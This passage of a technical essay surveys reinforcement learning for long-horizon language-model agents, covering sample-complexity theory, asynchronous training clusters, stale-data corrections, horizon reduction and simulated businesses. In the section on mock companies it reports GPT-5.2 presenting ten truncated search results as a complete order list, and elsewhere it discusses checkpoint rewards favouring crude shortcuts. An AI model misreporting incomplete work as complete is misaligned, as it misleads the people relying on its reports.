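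Theorists usually ask how many episodes an agent needs, and their answers look much more encouraging. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that people regard long horizons as very hard, while the best theoretical results barely depended on the horizon $H$. They suspected that the assumptions were hiding the difficulty. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) report in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work had assumed no single step could earn more than $1/H$ of the maximum total reward, which rules out an outcome reward at the end of the episode. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that if the limit applied only to the total reward, the number of episodes needed would grow polynomially with $H$.

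A proof in 2020 refuted the conjecture. For a fixed number of states and actions, the episodes needed grow at most like $(\log H)^3$, so going from 100 decisions to 10,000 multiplies the bound by only 8. Li and colleagues then removed the dependence on $H$ altogether. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one, with probability $1-\delta$, in at most

$$(|S||A|)^{O(|S|)}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^5}$$

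episodes, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

This is compatible with the straight line that Hilton and colleagues found, because an episode of $H$ steps provides $H$ observations of how the environment behaves. If an agent needs $a+bH$ steps, it needs $a/H+b$ episodes, which approaches $b$ as $H$ grows. This comparison treats $h$ as the length of the episode, which is only an analogy. The theory also limits the total reward to 1 however long the episode lasts, while the digit task gives up to 1 at every step. And the theory covers exploration, which the digit task doesn't need.

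The number of episodes needed for exploration also depends on the numbers of states and actions. With only ten states and five actions, Li and colleagues' bound is around $10^{17}$ episodes, even if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1. The 2020 bound grows only polynomially in both numbers, but that helps little when a language-model agent's state is its transcript, because the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the horizon. Two options at each of 300 decisions allow about $10^{90}$ different transcripts.

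### Newer scaling laws

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether small training runs can predict large ones. The Google DeepMind team trained agents with a critic on two games, StarPilot and Craftax. Average scores don't rise smoothly with training, so the team had agents compete for the higher score on the same game levels and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. Ratings fitted on small runs predicted the win rate to within about 6 percentage points at ten times the computation. At a hundred times, the predictions were about 11 points too optimistic.

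The best model size grew roughly as the 0.44 power of computation in both games, so a hundredfold larger budget calls for a model about 7 times as large and about 13 times as much experience. The largest Craftax run more than doubled the previous best score, from 20.6% to 54.0%, but it used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record. Zheng and colleagues aimed to use computation efficiently and did not count the cost of the environment, so their recipe is fine for a game but would suit a laboratory badly.

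For language models, Cheng and colleagues found that fitted curves reliably predicted results in mathematics at up to twice the computation, but results varied more on coding and planning.

Zheng and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.999 and did not vary the horizon. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the horizon using logic puzzles and found that the number of training updates grew as a power of the depth of reasoning.

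## Running training episodes that last hours

Working out which decisions mattered takes many episodes, and when their lengths vary, much of the computing cluster waits for the slowest. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Pacemaker* on software tasks that take only minutes. In one group of eight attempts, seven finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470. The group-relative method needs all eight scores to compute an average, so the seven finished attempts sat unused for more than five minutes. In a batch of 64 groups, the first 48 were complete after 314 seconds, but the rest took until 501.

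Incomplete groups can leave many finished attempts unavailable for training. If eight groups each have seven of their eight attempts done, none of the 56 finished attempts can be used yet, although 56 attempts would be enough to fill seven groups.

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, ran four training experiments on coding tasks and found that the processors doing the training were idle for 30% to 74% of the time. A common remedy is to start more attempts than an update needs and discard the unfinished ones once enough have finished. One of their runs discarded 60% of its attempts this way. This is very wasteful when an attempt takes hours, and it biases training towards attempts that finish quickly, which matters for laboratory work too.

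### One pool of machines or two

A cluster has to run the model to produce episodes and compute the changes to the parameters. In a *colocated* design, one pool of machines alternates between these jobs. All the machines run episodes and switch to training only when the last episode ends, so those that finish early sit idle.

An *asynchronous* design runs episodes and training at the same time on two fixed pools of machines. *K2-Horizon* (2026), about a family of open-source language models, explains that pausing at the end of each batch leaves machines idle while the longest attempts finish. The models' developers therefore trained some of them fully asynchronously. But machines can't switch between fixed pools, so the training machines sit idle when no group is complete, even if the episode pool is overloaded.

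Overlapping the two jobs also means training on episodes from an outdated policy, because the trainer keeps updating the policy while each episode runs. An episode's *staleness* is the number of updates made between the policy that generated it and the policy being trained on it.

Wang and colleagues derived a simple formula for the average staleness. Suppose each update uses $B$ groups, and the trainer makes $\mu$ updates before it sends the new parameters to the machines running episodes. At that point the scheduler tops up the queue to $(\varphi+\mu)B$ groups, where $\varphi$ is the extra work it starts ahead of need, measured in batches. Then

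$$\mathbb{E}[d]=\varphi+\frac{\mu-1}{2}$$

With $B=32$, $\mu=3$ and $\varphi=0.5$, the queue starts at 112 groups. The three updates leave 80, 48 and then 16 groups in the queue. Each update makes every remaining group one step staler, which adds 144 steps of staleness in total. In a steady state, this equals the total staleness of the 96 groups that the trainer uses, so they average 144/96 = 1.5 steps.

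The length of an episode doesn't appear in the formula because the limit on the queue fixes the staleness. If episodes are slow, the trainer simply waits for them. (The count also begins when a group enters the queue, which may be before its episodes start.)

### Moving machines while episodes run

Alibaba's QwenGyre, which Wang and colleagues described in September 2026, lets a few machines at a time switch between running episodes and training the model. It divides the cluster into *cells*, each of which can either run episodes or hold a complete copy of the model for training. The runs with the 122-billion-parameter model used eight cells of four servers, or *nodes*, and each cell could run up to 144 episodes at once.

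At the start of a cycle, all eight cells run episodes, up to 1,152 at once. The scheduler releases the first cell for training when at most 1,008 episodes are unfinished, since the other seven cells can handle that many. It can release the next at 864, and so on, provided that enough complete groups are ready to train on. One core cell keeps the master copy of the parameters. Cells that join later copy it, process a share of the batch and send their results to the core cell, which combines them into a single update. At the end of the cycle, the cells return to running episodes with the new parameters.

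The harness, Claude Code in these experiments, provides no general way to save a live episode and resume it later. If the model stops responding, the harness may time out, and the attempt fails for reasons unrelated to the policy. QwenGyre therefore puts a proxy between the harness and the model. When a cell switches to training, the proxy sends its episodes' model calls to another cell, and the system can copy over stored computations so that the new cell doesn't have to reprocess the whole history. The harness and the agent's files stay where they are. Switching a cell to training takes 8.5 seconds on average and switching it back takes 3.5, which is short compared with an episode lasting hours.

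A series of 12-update tests measured the effects separately. With two fixed pools of 16 nodes, one for training and one for episodes, the test took 25.1 hours. Moving eight nodes from training to episodes increased the time to 27.0 hours, because episodes tended to finish in bursts and the smaller training pool took longer to process each burst. Training on each group as soon as it was complete, instead of waiting for a full batch, cut the original 25.1 hours to 22.2. The full system took 16.1 hours.

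Qu and colleagues object that QwenGyre's switching rule ignores how long training will take. A cell that switches to training too early uses up the available groups and then waits for more. Their scheduler predicts how long both the training and the remaining episodes will take, and it was 1.30 to 1.84 times as fast as QwenGyre and two other systems. But their episodes took only minutes. In QwenGyre's 12-update test, all the training fitted within the time other cells spent running episodes, so better timing would probably help less there.

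### From a branching episode to training data

An attempt that lasts hours rarely produces one continuous transcript. When the model's context window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary. It also hands parts of the work to sub-agents, which have their own transcripts, and retries any that fail. Wang and colleagues describe one attempt at building a Python package that made 636 model requests and split into ten paths. Writing out all ten would have taken 1,716 messages, including 369 repeats, because several paths had the same beginning.

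QwenGyre stores each attempt as a tree in which paths with the same beginning share that part of the tree. The training update needs the exact context of each action because it changes the probability of that action given what the model had seen. Joining a sub-agent's transcript to the main agent's would train the model as if it had made choices with information it didn't have.

For each attempt, the system selects at most five paths, prioritizing the main agent's work, then its summaries, then the sub-agents' work, and finally their summaries. It counts each piece of model output only once, even if the output lies on several selected paths, and averages the losses within the attempt. Otherwise an agent that delegated a lot would have more influence on the update just because it had more transcripts. All the selected paths get the advantage of the whole attempt, so the tree doesn't solve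 credit assignment.

Training on one path per attempt took 41% as much computing time as training on all paths, but the scores were lower and the updates were less stable. Training on five paths per attempt took 75% as much time and matched the scores from training on all paths.

If all sixteen attempts in a group time out and score zero, the policy learns nothing from them. QwenGyre instead scores whatever files exist at the timeout. An unfinished repository that passes half of the tests then gets more credit than one that passes none, so the group-relative comparison works again. A language model evaluates the repositories using independently written tests. If the evaluator fails, the system retries it and, if time runs out, excludes the attempt instead of scoring it zero.

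About 6% of the 122-billion-parameter model's attempts hit the harness's time limit and got a score for their partial work. Another 0.9% used up the whole time budget without a valid score, and the system discarded them. Partial scoring does assume that half-finished work is worth something. This is reasonable for a repository with many tests, but less so for a laboratory experiment whose only measurement comes on the last day. (Training with time limits that gradually grow is another way to handle such attempts.)

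### What the run cost

The run that raised the 2.4-trillion-parameter model's score from 52.5% to 58.5% used four cells of 48 nodes, and its attempts averaged about 700,000 tokens. Training scores were similar under all three designs, so the choice of scheduler mostly affected how long training took.

At 512 episodes per update, the 48 updates used 24,576 episodes. Multiplying the 192 nodes by the running time gives the bill:

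| Design | Hours for 48 updates | Node-hours | Node-hours per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGyre | 75.4 | 14,481 | 0.59 |
| One shared pool | 91.5 | 17,562 | 0.71 |
| Two fixed pools | 134.6 | 25,834 | 1.05 |

So an episode used about 35 minutes of node time, including training. At an assumed $25 per node-hour, the run would cost about $360,000, or $15 an episode, not counting the cost of building the tasks.

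Compared with the shared pool, QwenGyre saved less time with this model than with the smaller one. Many attempts ended close to the time limit, so few cells could leave early.

The agent also needs somewhere to run its commands, usually a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and software. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers managed by the Kubernetes system, and cloud virtual machines. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes and so has an interest in the result. Startup times differed by a factor of up to 110, and virtual machines were the slowest. But a sequence of 150 actions took a total of 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, excluding the model's own time.

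The difference of about 19 seconds per attempt adds up to 5,316 machine-hours over a million attempts. It is less than 0.3% of the smaller Qwen model's average attempt, which lasts 1.93 hours.

Sandboxes were also a small part of the cost in Amazon's production training. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.1 million sandboxes in 122 training runs over two weeks. Sampled sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. Across three of the four sets of runs, sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the processors running and training the model. Training machines spent 65% to 78% of each update waiting for data, but in the updates that the team traced, getting a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9% of the time, while running the tests took 8% to 38%. Preparing grading sandboxes in advance cut the wait for one from about 6 seconds to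 0.1, but reserved far more computing capacity and gave no clear speedup in steady training.

Unreliable sandboxes are a bigger problem than slow ones. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper about training coding agents, reports that setup and checking take little time on average but occasionally very long. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 attempts at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour, because the account had reached its resource limits. Sandbox conditions can also change the reward. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of 500 known correct bug fixes got different verdicts under different conditions, mostly when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. A wrong verdict wastes much more work when the attempt took two hours.

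### If an episode took a week

Suppose each episode lasted a week and the trainer still made an update every two hours. Each episode would be about 84 updates stale when the trainer used it. Supplying 512 finished episodes every two hours would require about 43,000 episodes in progress at once, 37 times as many as the 122-billion-parameter run had room for.

Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by the heads of the company General Reasoning, say that in their experience up to eight updates of staleness is normally fine. They add that if episodes take weeks, the processors will have to sit idle to stay within that limit. The trade-off for week-long episodes, ignoring the first week's wait, is roughly:

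| Staleness allowed | Time between updates | Episodes in progress | Time for 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 512 | 50 weeks |
| 8 | 21 hours | 4,096 | 6 weeks |
| 84 | 2 hours | 43,008 | 4 days |

The last row is misleading. The first episode takes a week and the fifty updates then take only four days, so every episode used in those updates must have started before the first one. The trainer would be learning from a fixed set of episodes generated by the original policy, with no data on how the improved policy performed.

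One way to reduce this staleness is to give running episodes the new parameters as soon as they are available. The actions in a week-long episode would then range from 84 updates old at the start to current at the end, averaging about 42. Chen and colleagues saw a drawback when they paused attempts and resumed them under a newer policy. The newer policy continues from half-finished edits that it might never have made, and is then rewarded or penalized for the result. They suspect that this contributed to one run's low success rate.

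For the month-long shop, a limit of eight would allow an update about every four days. Fifty updates would take about six months instead of over four years, but roughly 4,000 shops would have to run at the same time.

Long episodes also give equipment more time to fail. If a sandbox has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any hour, the chance of a failure is 0.2% over a two-hour attempt and 15% over a week-long one. A group of sixteen week-long attempts has a 93% chance of losing at least one.

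### What corrections for stale data can do

The standard correction reweights old actions by how likely the current policy is to take them:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If the old policy chose design A half the time and the new one chooses it 80% of the time, old episodes with design A get a weight of 1.6 and those with design B get 0.4. For a single decision, this gives the right answer on average. The weight for a whole episode is the product of the weights for each action. If each of 300 actions has become 2% more likely, the product is about 380, and if each has become 2% less likely, it is about 0.002. A few episodes then dominate the update, which makes it very noisy.

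Most methods weight each token separately and ignore or limit extreme ratios. QwenGyre caps the weight at 5 and drops an attempt from the update if the policy has already moved far enough in the intended direction. This reduces noise but leaves some bias, because a token's ratio doesn't show whether the new policy would have reached that point.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found that this omission can ruin training. They used each large batch of answers to mathematics problems for 1,024 updates, so the average staleness, by the formula, was about 512 updates. Ordinary limits on the ratios discarded so much data that learning stalled at a lower accuracy. With looser limits, training progressed quickly and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to failed answers containing a token that the new policy had almost stopped producing. The tokens after it still got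 large updates, although the new policy would hardly ever reach them. Dropping those answers prevented the collapse, and the method matched or beat standard training on four of five models in about two-thirds of the time.

Reweighting also does not update the score. Suppose an old policy chose a good design for a repository and then failed because it wrote poor tests. A newer policy that writes better tests might succeed with the same design, but the record still shows a failure. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this *advantage staleness*. Its method uses a critic and also reweights the later prediction errors that go into an action's advantage. On mathematics with a small model, final accuracy was about the same at a staleness of 64 as at 8. On a search task, the method stayed stable, while most competing asynchronous methods collapsed late in training.

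Other results are less encouraging. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that allowing more staleness slowed early learning, most of all at their highest setting of 8. They also warn that discarding the stalest data removes long attempts and so favours short, easy problems. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, with or without the paper's correction.

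All these experiments used short tasks, so it is unclear whether a staleness of 84 is safe for week-long agent work. The number of updates is also a crude measure of how much the policy's behaviour has changed, which is what matters. No correction can add data the old policy never collected, such as the prices of a supplier it never tried.

Another approach avoids waiting for a group of attempts to finish. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) make one attempt per task and compare its reward with a critic's prediction, so each attempt can be used for training as soon as it finishes. On a set of real software bugs, this raised a model's success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for the group-relative method with the same correction for stale data. The developers of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model,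 used the method in its training. The method would also suit the shop, which can't run the same month twice. But it needs an accurate critic, and *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that the critic's initial training relied on a model and data pipeline that aren't public.

Taylor and Taylor suggest training the policy before an episode ends, using a critic's estimate of the final outcome. This keeps the processors busy but adds the critic's errors to the policy's training. For week-long tasks, the critic would still have to learn from some completed episodes.

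## Shortening the episodes: time limits, subgoals and larger actions

Better scheduling keeps machines busy during a long episode, but the score still arrives hundreds of decisions after the ones that determined it. *Horizon reduction* is any change that leaves fewer decisions between an action and the signal used to judge it. A trainer can stop attempts early, score them partway through, start them near the end of the task, or replace several actions with one larger action. Some of these changes also reduce the hours spent waiting for a score.

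### The same puzzle with more steps

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it isn't obvious that length itself causes problems. To isolate the effect of length, Kim, Cho and colleagues built tasks that need the same decision rules and kind of reasoning, and varied only the number of actions in a solution (*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, ICML, 2026). In Sudoku, they lengthened the task by leaving more cells empty. The main model was the small Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's short note on the study, *horizon length*.

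Length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the model improved steadily on short puzzles, while training on longer ones collapsed. One cause is exploration. An agent that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time completes 35% of ten-cell puzzles but only 4% of thirty-cell ones, so on longer puzzles it rarely has a success to learn from. The other cause is credit assignment, since after one wrong cell at the end, training also makes all the correct entries before it less likely.

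*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found a similar decline in a separate Sudoku experiment. After training with the group-relative method, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 85% of puzzles that needed 5 moves, 68% of those that needed 10, and 41% of those that needed 15. When trained with a critic instead, it solved 91%, 56% and 0%, because the critic never learned useful predictions from a reward that came only at the end. This is a reason not to rely on critics for slow tasks that reward only the outcome. The comparison between puzzle lengths is less clean than the one by Kim and colleagues, because the longer puzzles were probably also harder move by move. The untrained model's success fell from 64% on 5-move puzzles to 10% on 15-move puzzles, but it would have fallen only to about 26% if the moves had been equally hard.

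In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the horizon. The first was the *macro action*, which in Sudoku lets the agent fill several cells in one turn, so the same final reward is spread over fewer turns. The second was to score subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, so that a mistake in the last block no longer counts against the first. According to the paper's lay summary, both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

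The drawback of macro actions is that the agent acts several times without observing the results in between. WisPaper reports that bundles of a fixed size did worse than bundles whose size the model chose, partly because fixed ones can overshoot. This drawback matters less in Sudoku because the grid doesn't change between moves. A shop agent that commits to a week of orders on Monday can't react to what sells on Tuesday. It could instead set a rule, such as reordering milk whenever fewer than 20 cartons remain, and replace dozens of decisions with one. It might then need fewer months of trading to learn from, but each month would take just as long.

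Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with reduced horizons did better on longer versions of the same task. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. Higher accuracy per step would explain this. An agent that is 95% accurate on each cell finishes 28% of 25-cell puzzles and 10% of 45-cell ones. At 99% accuracy, it finishes 78% and 64%, so its success rate rises more on the longer puzzles, even though it never practised them. The benefit didn't extend to puzzles that need an unfamiliar solving technique.

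This explanation assumes that accuracy per step stays the same as tasks get longer, but it sometimes falls. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained by imitation on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Even when given a correct history of the task so far, it chose the right next action only 69% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50% of the time on sixteen-step tasks.

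### Time limits that grow

A limit on steps or hours cuts off the end of an attempt. Choosing one limit for the whole of training is difficult, as *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found with web agents. A limit of 20 steps made credit assignment noisy and slowed learning, but short limits produced fewer successes and so less training data. *Thinking vs. Doing* therefore started with a short limit and raised it during training.

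*KLong* applied the idea to attempts lasting hours. Its 106-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce machine-learning papers, which meant reading each paper, writing the code and running the experiments without seeing the original code. A second language model scored the work against a detailed list of requirements. This score stands in for the final outcome and can give partial credit for a half-reproduced paper.

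Before any reinforcement learning, the model imitated thousands of recorded attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This raised its average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average running time from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Reinforcement learning followed in stages:

| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 55.92 |
| 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
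| 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Fifty updates on 12-hour attempts would take 600 hours in sequence. Dividing the updates evenly among limits of 2, 4 and 6 hours would take 200 hours, but even the six-hour limit would have cut off an average attempt by the model before this training. Each stage added more training as well as more time, so some of the rise from 57 to 63 might have come without raising the limit.

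Results on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that the training did not target, were mixed. The model reached at least the median human result in six of 22 competitions, compared with five before reinforcement learning. It won a gold medal in one competition but lost a bronze in another, and its error at classifying leaves grew sixfold. Each result comes from a single attempt, so a difference of one competition is very weak evidence of improvement.

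Cutting attempts off also rewards haste. If an attempt stops after two hours, an agent scores higher by writing the easy parts immediately than by spending the first hour on a careful design. Early in a task, KLong's harness blocked the command for ending it. This stops the agent from giving up at that stage, but it can still take shortcuts. Scoring unfinished work, as QwenGyre also does, at least gives a slow but sound attempt some credit.

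Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, limited the number of tool calls instead of the hours. Their 9-billion-parameter agent answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. Early in training it used long attempts badly, and most of the extra searches only extended attempts that had already gone wrong, so they began with a smaller limit and raised it in steps to 75 turns. In a comparison run with 75 turns from the start, results were at first about the same as with a 25-turn limit, then got worse. That run also seems to have used a stronger model's guidance throughout, while the main run dropped it after five updates, so the limit may not be the only cause. The finished agent scored highest among agents of similar size on five of six benchmarks, usually by a few points.

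These schedules rise to a maximum that somebody picked in advance. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set the limit from the agent's own successes. If $P_{90}$ is the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished, the next limit is

$$K_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)K_t+\alpha\,(P_{90}+\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is some room for longer attempts and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the limit moves. With a limit of 30, a $P_{90}$ of 18, $\Delta=5$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the limit falls to 28.6. On two tool-use benchmarks, success stopped rising beyond a certain limit while the cost kept growing. The method settled near that point from either direction, had the best success rates at both model sizes tested, and used up to 25% fewer tokens on one of the benchmarks.

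The weakness is that an attempt counts as a success only if it finishes within the current limit. If the limit is 20 turns and a class of tasks needs at least 40, those tasks never enter the statistics on successful attempts, and the limit can stay low indefinitely.

Training on long attempts also has side effects. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recordings of different lengths. On a task with the text editor Vim, an agent trained on shorter recordings succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of interaction. An agent trained on recordings twice as long succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds. On another task, the agent trained on longer recordings often produced a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while fixing it. Eight attempts are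 too few to support firm conclusions, but this agent's successful runs were also slower across the whole test.

### Five checkpoints in a repository

Suppose a trainer divides the repository task into five stages, each with its own tests, and the agent has a 30% chance of passing each stage once it has passed the earlier ones. Its chance of finishing the whole repository is $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 412.

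| Checkpoint | Chance that one attempt gets this far | Chance that at least one of 16 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 9% | 78% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 12% |
| 5 (finished) | 0.24% | 3.8% |

If the trainer scores only the final pass or fail, about 96% of groups contain no success and give the policy no learning signal. If it scores the number of checkpoints passed, nearly every group contains attempts with different scores, and the average information per attempt rises from 0.025 bits to about 1.3. If the trainer can also save the container at each checkpoint and start new attempts there, sixteen tries at any stage have a 99.7% chance of at least one success and take roughly a fifth of the running time.

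Once training has raised the pass rate to 60% per stage, 7.8% of attempts finish the repository, and 73% of groups contain at least one such attempt. The trainer can then go back to scoring only the final result.

*h1* (2025) proves a general version of this for a simplified model in which an answer is correct only if every step is correct. Training directly on the final result requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Starting with short versions of the task and lengthening them avoids this growth, and in the model it is equivalent to rewarding each step.

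*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training with rewards for milestones raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on web tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%. The gain comes from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the milestones contributed.

An agent can reach a checkpoint in a way that doesn't help it finish. Suppose it writes a crude interface between modules that gives it a 90% chance of passing the first checkpoint but only a 20% chance of passing each later one. Its chance of finishing is 0.14%, compared with 0.24% with a careful interface. But it passes 1.12 checkpoints on average with the crude interface and 0.43 with the careful one, so training on the checkpoint count would favour the crude interface.

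Partial credit can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. With credit for each satisfied constraint, a 7-billion-parameter model produced fully valid plans for 62.8% of 1,000 test requests, compared with 60.9% with pass/fail scoring, a difference small enough to be chance. But its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%. When the model received partial credit only for satisfying a whole category of constraints, it averaged 42.9% on those benchmarks and produced fully valid plans for 58.9% of the requests.

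### Starting near the end

A trainer can use a recording of one successful attempt to train an agent with only the true outcome as the reward, without scoring intermediate steps. In a *reverse curriculum*, the agent starts just before the end of the recording, where a few actions are enough to finish. When it succeeds reliably from there, the trainer moves the starting point back a few steps, and repeats this until the agent starts at the beginning.

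The attempts get longer as the start moves back, so the credit problem returns. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, point out that the agent only has to reach a state from which it already knows how to finish, which may be a few actions away. They try several openings from the new starting point, and several completions from the state where each opening ends. If six of eight completions succeed after one opening and two of eight after another, the first opening gets more credit. The method then compares completions only with others that began from the same state.

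An agent trained only from states along a recording may fail once its actions take it off the recorded path. Du and colleagues add a final stage in which attempts begin at the normal start, so the agent practises in states that its own actions lead to. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 90.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 80.2% in WebShop, a simulated online store. The group-relative method had reached 72.8% and 56.8%, and an earlier reverse curriculum 83.0% and 61.0%, though the figures for both came from other papers.

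Reverse curricula save a lot of time when the environment can be restored. An attempt that starts nine-tenths of the way through a two-hour repository task takes about 12 minutes. But a laboratory would have to grow a culture for most of three days before the agent could practise the last step, and no one can return a real shop to the last week of a successful month.

### Matching points from a known solution

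A written solution can also supply the checkpoints. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use a language model to extract intermediate results from a solution, such as the lemmas in a proof. They divide each of the agent's attempts into segments and reward a segment for the number of new points it reaches:

$$\hat r_t=\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

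Here $\phi(s)$ is the number of points reached by state $s$. The agent doesn't see the solution and can get to each point in its own way.

Counting only the points an agent reaches would penalise one that finds a better route and skips some of them. So the method gives full credit for a point once the agent has reached everything that depends on it, and an agent that reaches the final answer gets credit for every point. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the best policies under this reward are the same as under the outcome reward.

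They also calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of an update. If each of $n$ points has probability $p$, the ratio for a pass/fail reward shrinks like $p^{n/2}$. At $p=0.3$, going from 5 points to 10 makes it about 20 times smaller, so offsetting the loss takes roughly 400 times as many attempts. With rewards for each segment, and under some further conditions, the ratio shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$. On very hard mathematics problems, where the model almost never found the answer, training on the points made progress while training on the outcome made none.

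The proof requires a policy that is certain to succeed, which may not exist outside mathematics. A shop, for example, can have a bad month under any policy. The crude interface can then regain its advantage, because an agent may do better by collecting safe points than by taking the best chance of reaching the goal. The method also assumes that progress is never lost. That holds for proved lemmas, but a later edit to a repository can break a module that had passed its tests.

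In some tasks, nobody can check progress partway through. An unsolved research problem has no reference solution to take subgoals from, and the laboratory experiment produces its only measurement on the third day. The shop produces many numbers along the way, but they are hard to interpret. A full stockroom on day ten might mean that the agent planned well or that nobody is buying.

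## Simulated workplaces: what they cost and what they leave out

A month of trading in a simulated shop takes only as long as the software and the model need to run it. Nobody loses money, and sixteen attempts can have the same street and suppliers, so the group-relative comparison works again.

### A company in a container

A simulated workplace needs a mock version of the company's software, a task and a grader. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a system developed at Microsoft in which agents handle requests for mock companies such as an online shop and a car insurer. They write a task as

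$$x=(b_0,\,g,\,\mathcal{T},\,\mathcal{U},\,\mathcal{C})$$

Here $b_0$ is the starting content of the company's databases, $g$ is what the customer wants, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, $\mathcal{U}$ is a second language model that plays the customer, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of hidden checks. Every attempt gets its own copy of the databases. The customer opens with an incomplete request and gives the missing facts only if the agent asks. At the end, each check $c_i$ returns 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

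$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

One wrong refund, or one change to somebody else's record, therefore makes the whole attempt fail.

Group-relative training on these rewards raised the average pass rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the model also became more consistent, passing 107 of the 507 test tasks on all 20 attempts after 50 updates, up from 38. A company would care more about this consistency than the average pass rate, because it can't let an agent attempt the same refund 20 times.

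In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, as a support agent for a fictional computer-parts retailer. The simulation reproduces some of the awkwardness of real business software, such as a search tool that returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate whether there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for one product, it got ten, going back only to the 18th, and reported them as the full list. After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each, GLM 4.6's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks at the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

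These tasks are still short. Those in ThinkingBox take about four to nine actions on average, depending on the company. Training in mock companies can evidently make agents better at customer service, but it is still far from teaching them to run a company.

### A year of trading in about a week

Andon Labs uses *Vending-Bench 2*, the best-known simulation of a whole business, to compare models rather than train them. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

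GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515 over five runs. GPT-6 Sol ranked second in September with an average of $14,428 (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

A run of one simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model produces 60 to 100 million tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the year would take 7 to 12 days to run, and a month would take 14 to 23 hours. With month-long episodes, fifty updates in sequence would take four to seven weeks, compared with over four years in a real shop. Nearly all of the simulation's running time is spent generating text, so faster chips would shorten it. At $15 per million tokens, a simulated month would cost $75 to $125, and the 25,600 episodes would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million.

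### What a task costs

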